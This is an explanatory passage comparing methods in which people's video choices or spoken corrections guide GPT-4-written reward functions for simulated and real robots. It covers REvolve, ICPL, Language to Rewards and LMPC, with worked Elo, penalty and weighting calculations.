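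## Choices between policies turned into fitness scores

A critique helps the language model decide what to change, but someone still has to judge whether the change helped. People can do this by watching videos of two policies and choosing the better one, but the search needs a comparison of all the policies in a batch. REvolve turns these choices into a full ranking using the rating system from competitive chess. In-context preference learning (ICPL) uses no ratings and has one person pick the best and worst policies in a small batch.

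### Many survivors instead of one

REvolve begins much as Eureka does. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs from a description of the task, and each program is used to train a policy. Eureka then keeps the best program and bases the next 16 on it. Hazra and colleagues object that this discards weaker programs that may contain something useful, and that the search can settle too early on one approach. REvolve instead keeps a database of programs, divided at random into 13 sub-populations that develop mostly on their own.

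It then makes each of the next 16 programs as follows:

1. A coin flip decides between mutation, which edits one parent program, and crossover, which combines two.
2. The software draws a sub-population at random, favouring those with a higher average rating.
3. It draws one or two parents from that sub-population, favouring higher-rated programs.
4. GPT-4 writes a new program from the parents' code and the raters' remarks about their policies.
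5. The new program trains a policy, and raters compare its videos with those of other policies.
6. The new program joins the sub-population if its rating is at least the average there. Otherwise REvolve drops it.

Programs also occasionally migrate from one sub-population to another. The search ends after seven generations (112 programs), or earlier if a policy's rating reaches the level of a human driver. REvolve then returns the policy with the highest rating.

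REvolve adds a new program to a sub-population only if its rating is at least the sub-population's average, so additions never lower that average. For example, if a sub-population holds two programs rated 1480 and 1560, a newcomer rated 1530 gets in because it exceeds the average of 1520, and the average rises to about 1523. Hazra and colleagues used the average instead of the maximum as the threshold to preserve variety. Under Eureka's rule, if the best of a batch is a fast runner with flailing arms, a slower runner with a good gait is permanently discarded. In REvolve, the slower runner can stay in the database and pass on its posture term three generations later.

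Splitting a small budget across many sub-populations leaves few programs in each. If 16 programs are placed at random in 13 sub-populations, only four or five sub-populations will typically start with the two parents that crossover needs. The 96 later programs average about seven per sub-population, while Eureka makes 16 attempts to improve a single program in every round. REvolve's approach is worthwhile only if the program that leads early often can't be improved much further.

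The preference for highly rated parents may also be weak. If the software uses the ratings themselves as weights, a program rated 1600 is only 1.14 times as likely to become a parent as one rated 1400, because chess ratings start from an arbitrary 1500. Most of the pressure to improve would then come from the entry rule.

### Two kinds of edit to a driving reward

In a mutation, GPT-4 changes one component of the reward. Hazra and colleagues print an example in which it rewrites the smoothness term of a driving reward:

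before: exp(−temp × |angular velocity|)

after: exp(−temp × average change in steering)

Angular velocity is how fast the car is turning. Under the old term, a car going round a bend loses reward even if its driver holds the wheel steady. Under the new term, it loses reward only when the steering keeps changing, which is closer to what a passenger means by a jerky ride.

Another mutation squares a ratio inside the steering penalty. The ratio grows with the size of the steering swings, and squaring it changes small and large swings in opposite directions:

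| Ratio before | Ratio after squaring | Effect on the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | a fifth of what it was |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | half |
| 1 | 1 | unchanged |
| 2 | 4 | double |
| 3 | 9 | triple |

With the penalty squared, small corrections now reduce the car's reward very little, while a swerve reduces it much more. Few raters would ask for a squared penalty, and most would struggle to say where a correction becomes a swerve. But they can still prefer the way the car drives under this penalty, and their choices then keep the squared version in the database. This is probably the paper's clearest example of a preference shaping the reward without anyone having put it into words.

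Crossover combines components from two parents. In the printed example, the first parent subtracts 1 for a collision and the second subtracts 100. The child gets its speed and distance terms from the first parent and its collision penalty from the second.

The change is smaller than it looks, because all these programs clip the total reward to between −1 and 1. Suppose a car hits an obstacle while driving at the ideal speed. The speed term is 1, and the distance term is close to 0 because the obstacle is so near. Ignoring the other terms, the first parent's total is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, while the child's is 1 + 0 − 100 = −99, which is clipped to −1. The child improves on the parent by giving this collision the lowest possible reward instead of a neutral one, but a penalty of 3 would have done the same.

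Hazra and colleagues describe crossover as combining the most effective components of each parent. But raters choose between whole policies, so GPT-4 has to work out which lines of code deserve the credit. The ratings also don't separate the reward's structure from its constants, so a good structure with a badly chosen constant can lose to a mediocre structure with a good one. In R*, Li, Hao and colleagues handle these separately, with one part of the system evolving the structure and another adjusting the parameters.

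### From wins to ratings

Raters in REvolve watch two video segments of 30 to 40 seconds each, from different policies, and choose one or call a tie. Hazra and colleagues prefer this to asking for a score because it reduces individual bias, such as some raters being stricter than others.

The Elo system turns these choices into ratings. Every policy starts at 1500. Before each comparison, the two ratings predict how often policy A should beat policy B:

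E = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

After the comparison, A's rating changes by

32 × (S − E)

where S is 1 if A won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it lost. B's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction.

Two new policies have equal ratings, so E is 0.5. If A wins, it gains 32 × 0.5 = 16 points and B loses 16, leaving A at 1516 and B at 1484. In a rematch, E for B is about 0.454, so B is expected to win about 45% of the time. If B wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.454), or about 17.5 points, because a win against a higher-rated opponent counts for more. B now has about 1501.5 and A about 1498.5.

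Each policy has won once, but B is three points ahead because it won more recently. The order of the comparisons therefore affects the ratings slightly. With a step as large as 32, luck affects them more than order does. Two equally good policies typically end up around 50 points apart after about 20 comparisons each.

A policy's rating also depends on its opponents. If raters compared policies only within their own generation, every generation would average 1500, because each policy gains the points its opponent loses. A policy rated 1490 in the seventh generation might then drive far better than one rated 1520 in the first, and the entry rule would wrongly reject it. The rule works only if new and older programs have ratings on the same scale, so raters need to compare them either directly or through common opponents.

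Raters also tick boxes for the aspects of the driving that they found satisfactory or in need of improvement. The software stores the ticks as text with the reward program and includes that text in the prompt when GPT-4 edits the program. The rating determines how likely a program is to become a parent, and the ticks suggest what to change in it. Ticking boxes is quicker than writing critiques, but raters can only report problems that the form's designers thought of.

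### Beating the automatic search at its own metric

Hazra and colleagues tested REvolve on driving, humanoid running and opening a door with a robot hand. In their conference slides, the methods rank in the same order on the manual fitness score and on the human ratings. REvolve comes first, followed by REvolve Auto, Eureka and the expert's reward. REvolve Auto is the same evolutionary search with the handwritten F in place of people.

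The label "Eureka" is misleading here, because the baseline under that name also used human feedback. The comparisons therefore test different things:

| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| REvolve and Eureka | the search rule, a population against a single survivor |
| REvolve and REvolve Auto | the source of feedback, people against F |
| REvolve Auto and Eureka | both |

The first row is the fairest evidence for the evolutionary part of REvolve, since people supplied the feedback on both sides.

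The overall order in the slides also leaves out an exception. In the paper by Hazra and colleagues, Eureka has a higher Elo rating than REvolve Auto for the humanoid. The task asked for human-like movement, which F does not measure, so it makes sense that raters preferred a simpler search that involved people to a more elaborate one that optimised speed.

A new group of raters produced the final ranking. This matters because a search guided by ten people could fit those people's tastes, and asking them again would not show whether others agree.

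A policy rated 1586 is expected to win only about 54% of comparisons with one rated 1557, a gap of 29 Elo points. With a gap of 100 points, the higher-rated policy is expected to win 64%, and with 200 points, 76%. A single comparison between two new policies already puts them 32 points apart. An order based on gaps of about 30 points could easily change with another set of raters.

More surprisingly, REvolve, which selected its programs using people's choices, scored higher than REvolve Auto on the manual fitness score F. REvolve Auto should have had the advantage on this measure because it used F to select its programs.

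One plausible reason is that F gives little guidance early in the search. It gives 0 to every humanoid that falls and every hand that fails to open the door, so if most of the first 16 policies fail, F cannot rank the failures. A rater can prefer the humanoid that took five steps before it fell, and the next generation then starts from a policy that almost runs. If this is right, human feedback helps even when raters are judging the same goal that F measures.

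The feedback text may matter as much as the human choices. The human-guided runs changed both how programs were selected and what GPT-4 read about them, so the gain could come from the ticked boxes alone. In the Gran Turismo experiment, far fewer agents were valid when a language model wrote the comments, which suggests that the text matters. Separating the two effects would require two more versions of REvolve, one with human choices and automatic text, and the other with selection by F and human text.

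The result could also be due to luck, because the experiments used two random seeds and reinforcement learning often varies a good deal from one seed to the next. Two runs can show a large, consistent difference, but they give little evidence about a small one. I am more confident that human feedback did not worsen F than that it improved F.

### A best and a worst out of six

In *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) ask for simpler judgements. GPT-4 writes six reward programs a round and replaces any that crash until all six run. Each program trains a policy with PPO, and one person watches the six videos and enters the numbers of the best and the worst. After five rounds, the person picks a final winner from the winners of each round.

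For the next round, GPT-4 receives the code of both chosen programs, labelled as a good and a bad example, with the values of each reward component during training. It also gets the component values of all earlier winners and a second language model's description of how each winner's code differs from the previous winner's. The prompt includes an instruction to modify the good example and not to build on the bad one, and it never contains a fitness score.

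Yu and colleagues measure human effort in comparisons. Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four. That makes nine per round and 45 over five rounds. The final choice among the five winners takes four more, for a total of 49.

Almost half of that effort goes into finding the worst policy, and the benefit is uncertain. When Yu and colleagues removed both the bad example and the history of earlier winners from the prompt, results improved on three of nine tasks, stayed the same on two and got worse on four. The largest loss was on opening a cabinet, where the score halved. The test doesn't show whether raters should pick out the worst video, because it removed more than one thing at once and the runs varied a lot.

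Like Eureka, ICPL starts each round from the previous round's winner, even if an earlier round produced a better policy. It keeps earlier winners only as records in the prompt and as candidates for the final pick.

### What simulated raters can and cannot show

In the first experiment, Yu and colleagues used a program instead of human raters. It picked the policies with the highest and lowest task scores, so its choices always matched the fitness score. GPT-4 saw which reward functions won and lost, but not by how much.

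They compared ICPL with three older methods of preference-based reinforcement learning: PrefPPO, PEBBLE and SURF. These methods train a neural network to predict the reward at every step from people's choices between recorded runs. For runs 0 and 1, with total predicted rewards T₀ and T₁, the network's predicted chance that a person prefers run 1 is

exp(T₁) / (exp(T₀) + exp(T₁))

This is the Elo formula in a different unit, where one point of total reward equals about 174 Elo points. But Elo gives each policy one number, while the network has to learn a reward for every situation the robot might meet. The network also starts with no information about what running is, so it needs far more choices than Elo does. Yu and colleagues mention an earlier finding that learning to press a button took more than 10,000 choices.

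The table below covers the five tasks that people also judged later. For the quadcopter, the score is minus the distance from its target, so values closer to zero are better. For the ant and the humanoid, the score is forward speed, and for the two hands it is the number of times in a row they turn an object to the requested position. "GPT-4 alone" means that GPT-4 wrote 30 programs with no feedback, the same number that ICPL tries in five rounds.

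| Task | Best older method, 15,000 comparisons | GPT-4 alone | ICPL, simulated rater | ICPL, real raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.231 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Ant | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow Hand | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro Hand | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

Each number is the highest score from five runs. Yu and colleagues conclude that ICPL reduces the number of comparisons at least thirtyfold, and the reduction would be about 300-fold against methods given 15,000 comparisons.

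GPT-4 without feedback already beat the older methods on these five tasks, because it had read the task description and the simulator's code and they had not. This accounts for most of ICPL's advantage over those methods, and for about 70% of its lead over the best of them on the humanoid. The choices between policies contributed the difference between the third and fourth columns, which is large for the ant and the Shadow Hand but small for the Allegro Hand, where the scores of repeated runs varied by several points.

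A more informative comparison is with Eureka, which Yu and colleagues reran with six working programs a round and access to the task score. It reached 9.06 on the humanoid, 10.86 on the ant and 11.53 on the Shadow Hand, and ICPL matched or slightly beat these results without access to any scores. When the language model is given the winning program and a record of how each component behaved in training, the score seems to add little. This makes the method well suited to human raters, who can pick a winner much more reliably than they can score it.

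The rewrites can be modest. In one simulated humanoid run, the first winning reward function combined three terms, for speed, for staying close to 5 metres per second and for small actions, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Over the next three rounds GPT-4 changed the weights to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and in the fifth it added a term for an upright torso. The task score rose from 5.80 to 8.23.

The new weights give a humanoid that is just starting to learn a stronger incentive to run. In the first version, standing still earns about 0.27 per step, mostly from the term for small actions, while running at 4 metres per second with vigorous movements earns about 0.43, or 1.6 times as much. By the fourth version, standing still earns 0.12 and running earns 0.40, or 3.3 times as much. The change is in the right direction, but one run isn't enough to tell how much of the gain came from it, because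 training results vary by chance from round to round.

### Seven volunteers

For the human trials, Yu and colleagues recruited seven volunteers, five for the standard tasks and two for a new jumping task. None had worked on these tasks before. The researchers dropped three tasks that GPT-4 solved without feedback. They also dropped a task in which a four-legged robot had to follow random speed commands, because a video does not show whether the robot followed them.

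On the five remaining tasks, real raters did about as well as the simulated rater on the quadcopter and worse on the others. They achieved about two-thirds of the simulated rater's improvement over GPT-4 alone on the ant, a third on the Shadow Hand, a fifth on the Allegro Hand and less than a tenth on the humanoid. Yu and colleagues claim a benefit over GPT-4 alone on three of the five tasks, which is a fair reading. The real raters' best score is higher than GPT-4's on all five, but on the humanoid the difference is only 0.09, far less than the variation between runs.

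Two details make the human results hard to compare with the rest. The trials with people used GPT-4o, while the column for GPT-4 alone repeats the figures from the simulated experiment, which used an older GPT-4. Part of any gain could come from the newer model. The scoring also puts the volunteers at a disadvantage, because their runs count the policy they finally picked, even when another policy had a higher task score, while the simulated runs count the highest score reached.

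A humanoid run shows the kind of mistake people made. The six policies in the first round had task scores of 0.59, 2.74, 4.52, 0.19, 2.52 and 5.94, which the volunteer could not see. The volunteer correctly ruled out two humanoids that mostly spun on the spot and two that were slow, which left the policies that scored 4.52 and 5.94. The volunteer then estimated speed from how quickly each humanoid left the picture, but the two ran in slightly different directions, and the volunteer chose the slower one.

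The search recovered from the error by the second round. The policies chosen over the five rounds scored 4.52, 6.07, 6.81, 6.36 and 6.98. In the fourth round, the volunteer again chose the second-best policy, at 6.36, over the best, at 6.81. As long as people reject the spinners and pick something near the top, the next batch starts from a reasonable program. This may also explain why the humanoid gained so little from real raters. Once the obvious failures are gone, the remaining policies differ in speed by amounts that are hard to see, and the final score measured only speed.

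### A jump with both legs

The jumping task is a better test of the need for human feedback. The instruction was to make a humanoid "jump like a real human", and there was no formula for scoring that. In the most common result, the humanoid lifted one leg, pushed off with the other and lowered the first leg late to stay in the air longer. A formula based on height would accept this trick because the humanoid does leave the ground.

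In the first round, the volunteer rejected this behaviour and chose a humanoid that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never left the floor. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid was bending both knees and lowering its upper body before take-off. Yu and colleagues argue that selecting for height would have kept the leg-lifting version, which tended to improve little in later rounds.

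They did not run that version of the search, so the claim about height is untested. Still, it is striking that the volunteer picked a policy that failed the task over policies that technically succeeded. A rater can select for promise, as one might pick a beginner with good form over a stronger one with bad habits, while a fitness score measures only what the policy achieves now. This ability could explain some of REvolve's advantage on F, since its raters also chose between policies when most of them were poor.

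Yu and colleagues showed 20 new volunteers the ICPL jump and one from GPT-4 working without feedback. Seventeen preferred the ICPL version. If the volunteers had been indifferent, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time. The control was demanding, since a volunteer had picked its best video from five runs of 36 programs each. The choices during the search must therefore have contributed something beyond what comes from generating more programs and letting a person choose at the end. As with Eureka's running humanoids, though, the volunteers all compared a single pair of policies.

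A person choosing between policies can only pick a behavior that some program has already produced. The volunteer could pick the two-legged attempt only because one of the first six programs happened to produce it. If all six had lifted one leg, the volunteer could not have asked for anything else, while a person writing comments could have typed "use both legs". Yu and colleagues report that ICPL's results depend on how varied the first programs are, and suggest letting people explain their choices in words. REvolve's ticked boxes are a limited form of this. Its 13 sub-populations help keep later generations varied, but they cannot add variety that the first batch lacked.

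### Ranking settings instead of programs

Later systems have moved the choices to other points in the search. In the Gran Turismo system, GPT-4.1 makes the pairwise choices, so people have much less to watch. This works as long as the model's choices match people's, as they mostly did for racing, but it may be harder for the model to judge whether a jump looks human.

Yu and colleagues also describe a concurrent system for four-legged robots by Clark, Hejna and Sadigh, *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (2025). Its language model proposes values for the reward's parameters, people rank the resulting movements, and the system learns from the rankings which values they prefer. There are far fewer possibilities to search than with programs, so each ranking can narrow the search further. But the parameters must already cover whatever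 people care about. If none of them concerns the use of both legs, ranking will not produce a two-legged jump, whereas GPT-4 in ICPL can write a new reward term for it.

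## Language corrections to reward parameters under model-predictive control

With a correction such as "lift it higher", a person can ask for the behaviour they want instead of comparing videos until some program produces it. They usually see the result within a minute or two.

The loop has only one reward function at a time, so there is no population and nothing to rank. The language model changes numbers in that reward function, and a planner starts pursuing the new numbers straight away, without training a policy. One round is

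ψ′ = LLM(conversation, c)

where c is the correction, the conversation contains the earlier instructions and the code written for them, and ψ′ is the new set of reward parameters. Text2Reward's critiques also go to a language model one at a time, but each of them costs a full training run.

### A reward built from targets

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, built a system of this kind on GPT-4. (This is Wenhao Yu, not the Yu of ICPL.) Their reward is a negative weighted sum of penalties:

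R(s, a) = −[w₁ · n₁(r₁) + w₂ · n₂(r₂) + …]

Here s is the state of the world and a is the robot's action. Each residual r is the difference between a quantity the simulator measures and its target. For torso height, r = h − ψ, where h is the current height and ψ is the target. The norm n turns the residual into a penalty, which in the experiments is the residual squared. The weight w sets how much each penalty counts. A robot that meets every target has no penalties and gets a reward of 0, the highest possible.

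For a simulated robot dog, the researchers wrote eleven kinds of reward term, covering the torso's position, angle and speed and the position of each foot. GPT-4 chooses the targets for these terms but cannot add new ones. Yu and Xia (2023), in the blog post *Language to rewards for robotic skill synthesis*, write that producing a correct reward from scratch was still hard for GPT-4, and that users would have to understand the code to correct its mistakes. Because the terms are fixed, the researchers can connect "foot height" to the right quantity before anyone uses the system, which prevents faults like the wrongly connected foot penalty in Eureka's humanoid dialogue.

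### What "higher" changes

Suppose the dog is crouching with its torso at its target height, 0.20 metres above the ground. The user says "higher", and GPT-4 raises the target to 0.30 metres, the normal standing height. The height term has a weight of 1.0, so the penalty rises from 0 to 1.0 × (0.20 − 0.30)² = 0.01. The planner can remove this penalty by straightening the dog's legs, so the dog stands up.

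Now the user says "higher" again, hoping to see the dog on its hind legs. In that pose the torso is vertical and about 0.65 metres up. If GPT-4 changes only the height target, to 0.65, the reward still penalizes that pose because of its pitch, the angle at which the torso tilts up or down. The pitch target is still 0, with a weight of 0.6, and a vertical torso has a pitch of 1.57 radians.

| Pose | Height penalty | Pitch penalty | Reward |
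|---|---|---|---|
| On four feet | 1.0 × (0.30 − 0.65)² = 0.12 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Upright on two feet | 0 | 0.6 × 1.57² = 1.48 | −1.48 |

The dog earns more reward on four feet than upright, so it won't stand up. It may stretch its legs and lean back slightly, because a small tilt reduces the reward very little. Repeating "higher" is almost useless, because standing upright would earn more than staying on four feet only once the height target passed about 2.6 metres.

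Cutting the pitch weight from 0.6 to below 0.05 or raising the height weight above 12 would solve the problem, but GPT-4 could do neither. Although Wenhao Yu and colleagues describe it as adjusting both weights and targets, the functions it can call for the dog have no weight argument. The prompt also does not allow it to leave the pitch blank, so it has to change the pitch target to 90 degrees. The upright dog then incurs no penalty for pitch or height.

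In one of the paper's printed samples, which came from a reduced version of the system, GPT-4 made almost exactly this mistake. Asked to make the dog stand on two feet, it set the torso height to 0.6 metres and the pitch to 0. In all three printed samples from the full version, it set the height to 0.65 metres and the pitch to 90 degrees.

### Two language-model stages and a planner

In the full version, GPT-4 first fills in a form describing the movement, an extra step that Wenhao Yu and colleagues call the Motion Descriptor. The form has blanks for the torso's height, tilt and heading, and optional lines for lifting a foot or stepping at a certain rhythm. In the second stage, the Reward Coder, GPT-4 translates the completed form into function calls that set the targets.

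The form helps because it has a blank for tilt right next to the one for height. A person asking for "higher" isn't thinking about tilt, and GPT-4 is less likely to leave it out when there is a blank to fill. Users can also read the completed form. But GPT-4 fills in the whole form again after every message, even if only one line needs to change, so it can alter things the user was happy with.

MuJoCo MPC, an open-source planner based on the MuJoCo physics simulator, then uses model-predictive control to turn the reward into movement. It replans at every step, so a new target takes effect at the next plan. The user can watch the dog start to rise while the planner is still improving its solution.

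For the dog, the planner uses iLQG, which produces smooth, accurate movements. For a robot hand, it uses Predictive Sampling, which works better with rewards that change abruptly.

Planning avoids training a policy, but the planner looks only a short way ahead, so it still needs a shaped reward that increases with progress towards the goal. Without the first stage, GPT-4 often rewarded an open drawer but omitted a reward for moving the hand towards the handle. When the hand was far from the handle, the planner then had no reward to guide it there.

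### A moonwalk in four instructions

The clearest example of correction in the paper is a conversation in which someone teaches the robot dog to moonwalk.

| What the person asked for | What GPT-4 changed |
|---|---|
| Stand upright on the two back feet | Torso height 0.65 m, pitch 90 degrees, front paws at 0.65 m |
| Stop holding the front paws at a set height | Removed the targets for the front paws |
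| Do a moonwalk in this posture | Body moves at −0.2 m/s, back feet swing by −0.2 m |
| Walk backwards while the feet swing as if going forwards, at 0.5 m/s | Body moves at −0.5 m/s, back feet swing by +0.2 m |

After the third instruction, the body and the feet were both set to move backwards, which is just walking backwards. In the fourth instruction, the user explained what a moonwalk is, and GPT-4 fixed the error by changing a minus sign to a plus.

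The person supplied much of the skill, though. They had to notice that the feet were swinging the wrong way and describe the right way in terms GPT-4 could turn into a number. In the second instruction, they also told GPT-4 to leave the paws "to the controller", which would not occur to someone who didn't know how the system worked.

In the paper's other interactive example, a robot arm with a five-fingered hand puts an apple in a drawer. The person asked it to open the drawer, put the apple inside, let go and move the hand away, and then close the drawer. These instructions were steps of one task rather than corrections, and the person had to give them separately because the system could not yet handle rewards that change over time. The person also told GPT-4 to assume the drawer was on the floor so that the hand wouldn't need to lift the apple.

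Both conversations show that a person can steer a robot this way. Wenhao Yu and colleagues don't report how many such conversations they tried or how many succeeded, so the examples don't establish how reliably it works.

### Seventeen tasks, mostly with one instruction

The paper's main result comes from a separate benchmark of 17 tasks, nine for the dog and eight for the arm and hand. The system reliably handled about 90% of them, compared with 50% for Code as Policies, a baseline in which GPT-4 writes a program from ready-made movements. These include walking at a given speed and moving the hand to a given point. For each task, GPT-4 wrote ten reward programs, and the researchers ran each one 50 times. The full system had a clearly higher success rate on 11 tasks and did about as well as the alternatives on the other six.

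Only two of the tasks include a follow-up instruction. In one, the dog lifts a paw and then has to lift it higher. In the other, it lifts one paw, then the diagonally opposite one, and then spins. The researchers wrote these follow-ups in advance, so they didn't depend on what the dog did after the first instruction. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about corrections, though it is good evidence that GPT-4 can turn a sentence into sensible targets.

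Success in the benchmark also depended on criteria the researchers had set beforehand. To pass the lifting task, for example, the hand had to keep the object above 0.4 metres for one second.

Over 50 runs of each reward program, the planner succeeded almost every time on most tasks when the reward was right, but it was less consistent on difficult ones, such as standing on two feet or setting a banana upright. A user who sees the dog fall over can't tell whether the targets are wrong or the planner failed by chance. If they correct a reward that was fine, they may make it worse. Running the same reward again before correcting it would be an easy safeguard.

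The researchers also tried pushing and grasping objects with a real robot arm. They had to add a penalty for fast, jerky movement because the planner kept finding manoeuvres in simulation that the arm could not perform.

### Goals that are hard to put into words

Wenhao Yu and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to write a new form for each type of robot, and that fixed terms trade flexibility for stability, since GPT-4 cannot reward anything the terms leave out.

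The researchers give "walk gracefully" as an example of a goal that is hard to describe. A user could ask the dog to step more softly or lift its feet less, and the form has blanks for some of these changes. But the user would first have to work out which of several dozen numbers make a walk graceful. A rater in ICPL only has to recognise which of the walks shown are more graceful. Corrections work best when the person can name what is wrong, a case that Polanyi's remark about tacit knowledge does not cover. The researchers suggest letting users show the system a video of the movement they want.

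*Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences* (2025) instead fits a model to people's preferences using standard tools for binary classification, and a model-predictive controller then uses the fitted model as its objective. People don't have to explain what they like, but they have to provide enough judgements to fit the model. Language corrections can require less feedback, since one good sentence can be enough to fix a behaviour such as a moonwalk.

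### Predicting the rest of the conversation

In Language to Rewards, GPT-4 learns from a correction only while the conversation stays in its prompt, so the next user who asks for a moonwalk may have to repeat the correction. In *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control*, Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024) tried to make corrections last by training a language model on past teaching conversations.

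The title is easy to misread, because the robots in this study also move under MuJoCo MPC. "Language model predictive control" refers to something else. The language model predicts how the rest of the teaching conversation will go, including what the person will say, and uses the prediction to choose its next reply. It works like this:

1. The person types a message, and the model writes eight possible continuations of the conversation, with the person's future messages and its own future code.
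2. The software keeps the continuations that reach an end within a length limit. The model has trained only on successful conversations, so the software treats reaching an end as a predicted success.
3. It picks the continuation with the fewest remaining messages and uses only the first piece of code from it. If none of the eight reaches an end, it picks one at random.
4. The robot moves, the person replies, and the process starts again.

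This resembles robot control, with messages in place of movements. Suppose three of the eight continuations reach an end, after one, two and four more messages. The robot then runs the code from the shortest one, which is predicted to satisfy the person soonest.

Liang and colleagues call this version LMPC-Rollouts. They also trained a simpler version, LMPC-Skip, to predict the code that ended the conversation successfully, without first predicting the messages in between.

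Their reward code is also more flexible than the 2023 system's. The model can set the weights itself, which GPT-4 could not do in the example with the dog's pitch. It can also write conditions for moving from one reward to the next. For example, to pass an apple between two grippers, the code rewards lifting the apple until it is 0.25 metres higher, rewards bringing it to the other gripper, and then sets the first gripper's weight to zero so that it lets go. With such conditions, one message could in principle cover the whole job with the apple and the drawer.

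### Thirty-five teachers

The 35 teachers were not researchers or engineers and did not know the language model or the robot code. Of the 29 whose backgrounds Liang and colleagues describe, 15 counted as technical, and 26 rated their familiarity with machine-learning models at 1 or 2 out of 5. They were not experts, but they had practised in pilot sessions and then taught about ten sessions a day.

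The teachers taught 78 tasks on five simulated robots: a robot dog, a mobile robot with an arm, two different two-armed robots, and an arm with a three-fingered hand. In each session, the software gave the teacher a random task, and the teacher typed instructions and watched the result. The researchers asked the teachers to comment on the robot's behaviour, not the code. A teacher could send at most seven messages before the session counted as a failure.

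The teacher judged whether a session had succeeded, rather than a formula, by clicking "success" or "failure" after watching the robot. The teacher could also rate each reply as good or bad. When the study compared models, the software chose one at random without telling the teacher which, so a lenient teacher would have been lenient towards every model. The study used these clicks both to select conversations for training and to measure whether training had helped.

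The training data came from 299 successful conversations. A larger model reworded the teachers' messages to add variety. The base model was Google's PaLM 2-S, now long out of date. The table shows results on 27 tasks that the researchers held back from training.

| Model | Success on the first message | Success after corrections | Total success | Messages per successful session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
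| PaLM 2-S, no extra training | 17.5% | 21.9% | 39.4% | 2.4 |
| PaLM 2-S with similar past examples in its prompt | 27.9% | 24.0% | 51.9% | 2.0 |
| LMPC-Skip | 41.7% | 17.8% | 59.4% | 1.6 |
| LMPC-Rollouts | 34.8% | 31.5% | 66.3% | 1.9 |

Even before any training, corrections more than doubled the original model's success rate, from 17.5% to 39.4%. The paper's abstract reports that training reduced the number of corrections from 2.4 to 1.9, but these figures include the first instruction, so the actual number fell from about 1.4 to 0.9 per successful session. These averages leave out failed sessions, which typically ran to five or six messages.

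The best measure of how well a model takes correction is how often later messages lead to success after its first attempt fails. This happened in about 27% of such sessions for the original model, about 31% for LMPC-Skip, and 48% for LMPC-Rollouts. The difference fits their training, in which LMPC-Skip learned to get the answer right immediately and LMPC-Rollouts learned how conversations recover from a wrong answer. Liang and colleagues suggest using LMPC-Skip for the first message and LMPC-Rollouts for the rest.

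Each model had roughly a hundred sessions on these tasks. That is enough to distinguish 39% from 66%, but the difference in total success between the two trained versions could be chance. The gains are also unlikely to come from teachers getting better with practice, because their success with the original model barely changed between the first and second halves of the study.

The median exchange took 56 seconds, most of which the teacher spent watching the robot. The median ranged from 41 seconds for the dog to 97 for the arm with the three-fingered hand. That speed required a lot of hardware, with each teacher connected to a machine with 128 processor cores. For one of the two-armed robots, the researchers slowed the simulation to a quarter of real time so that the planner could keep up.

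### Good teachers, new robots and real ones

Some teachers did much better than others, so Liang and colleagues ranked them by success rate, with more credit for difficult tasks, and labelled the best ones "top-user" in the training data. The trained model then responded to everyone as though they were a top user. Without these labels, LMPC-Rollouts scored 10.5 percentage points lower on unseen tasks. Training only on the top users' sessions did even worse, so the model also needed the variety of the other teachers. The researchers ran this test on only two of the robots.

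The ranking used the teachers' own success clicks, so being a "top user" could partly reflect a willingness to accept sloppy behaviour. This is unlikely to explain the gains, because teachers outside the top group also did better with the trained model in the blind comparison.

Somewhat surprisingly, the top users gave fewer exact numbers than the others and were kinder to the robot. Many started with a simple instruction and added detail only if the robot got it wrong. One compared the exchange to talking to a toddler who knows physics terms such as yaw and pitch. Mixing simple instructions with technical terms probably suits a reward made of targets, since a word like "pitch" identifies the right parameter.

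The skill also carried over to unfamiliar robots. The researchers trained the model on conversations about three of the robots and tested it on the other two, which had different functions to call. LMPC-Rollouts raised the success rate by 31.5 percentage points over the original model, and LMPC-Skip raised it by 18.6 points. This suggests that the model learned something general about responding to people, and not only reward settings for particular robots. A second round of training, on conversations with the improved models, brought no further gain.

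The evidence from real robots is more limited. Across eight tasks, with four or five attempts at each, average success rose from 54% to 75%. The whole increase came from hopping, trotting and pushing a can, while success rates on the other five tasks did not change. The number of messages in successful sessions stayed at 2.9.

The real robot dog needed faster control than the planner could provide, so the researchers trained a policy to imitate the planner across many reward settings, with the settings as one of its inputs. They trained it once, before any teaching, and corrections could still take effect without retraining.

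A behaviour that satisfies a teacher in simulation may still fail on the real robot. Knocking over a can with LMPC-Rollouts worked every time in simulation but only 20% of the time in reality, because the real arm moved too slowly to topple it. The robot dog could hop while turning in simulation but often tripped after a few hops in reality.

### Tuning a planner by conversation since 2025

*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) applies the same idea to cars, letting passengers adjust a simulated car with remarks such as "I am feeling dizzy". The planner samples many sequences of controls, calculates a cost for each, and averages them with more weight on the lower-cost ones. The cost is a reward with the sign reversed, and it includes penalties for leaving the lane, missing the target speed, steering sharply and risking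 a collision.

The language model gives each of six weights a whole number up to 10. The software then divides each number by the average of all six and multiplies the result by a standard value that experts chose. Dividing by the average keeps the overall cost in a sensible range, but it also means that raising one number lowers the other five weights. Suppose all six numbers are 5, and the model responds to the dizzy passenger's request for a smoother ride by raising the penalty for quick steering to 10. The average rises to 5.83, so the steering penalty becomes 1.71 times its standard value and the other five drop to 0.86 times theirs. One of those five is the penalty for small collision risks, so the car also becomes slightly less careful. A separate, very large penalty for collision risks above a threshold stays fixed, so the main protection remains.

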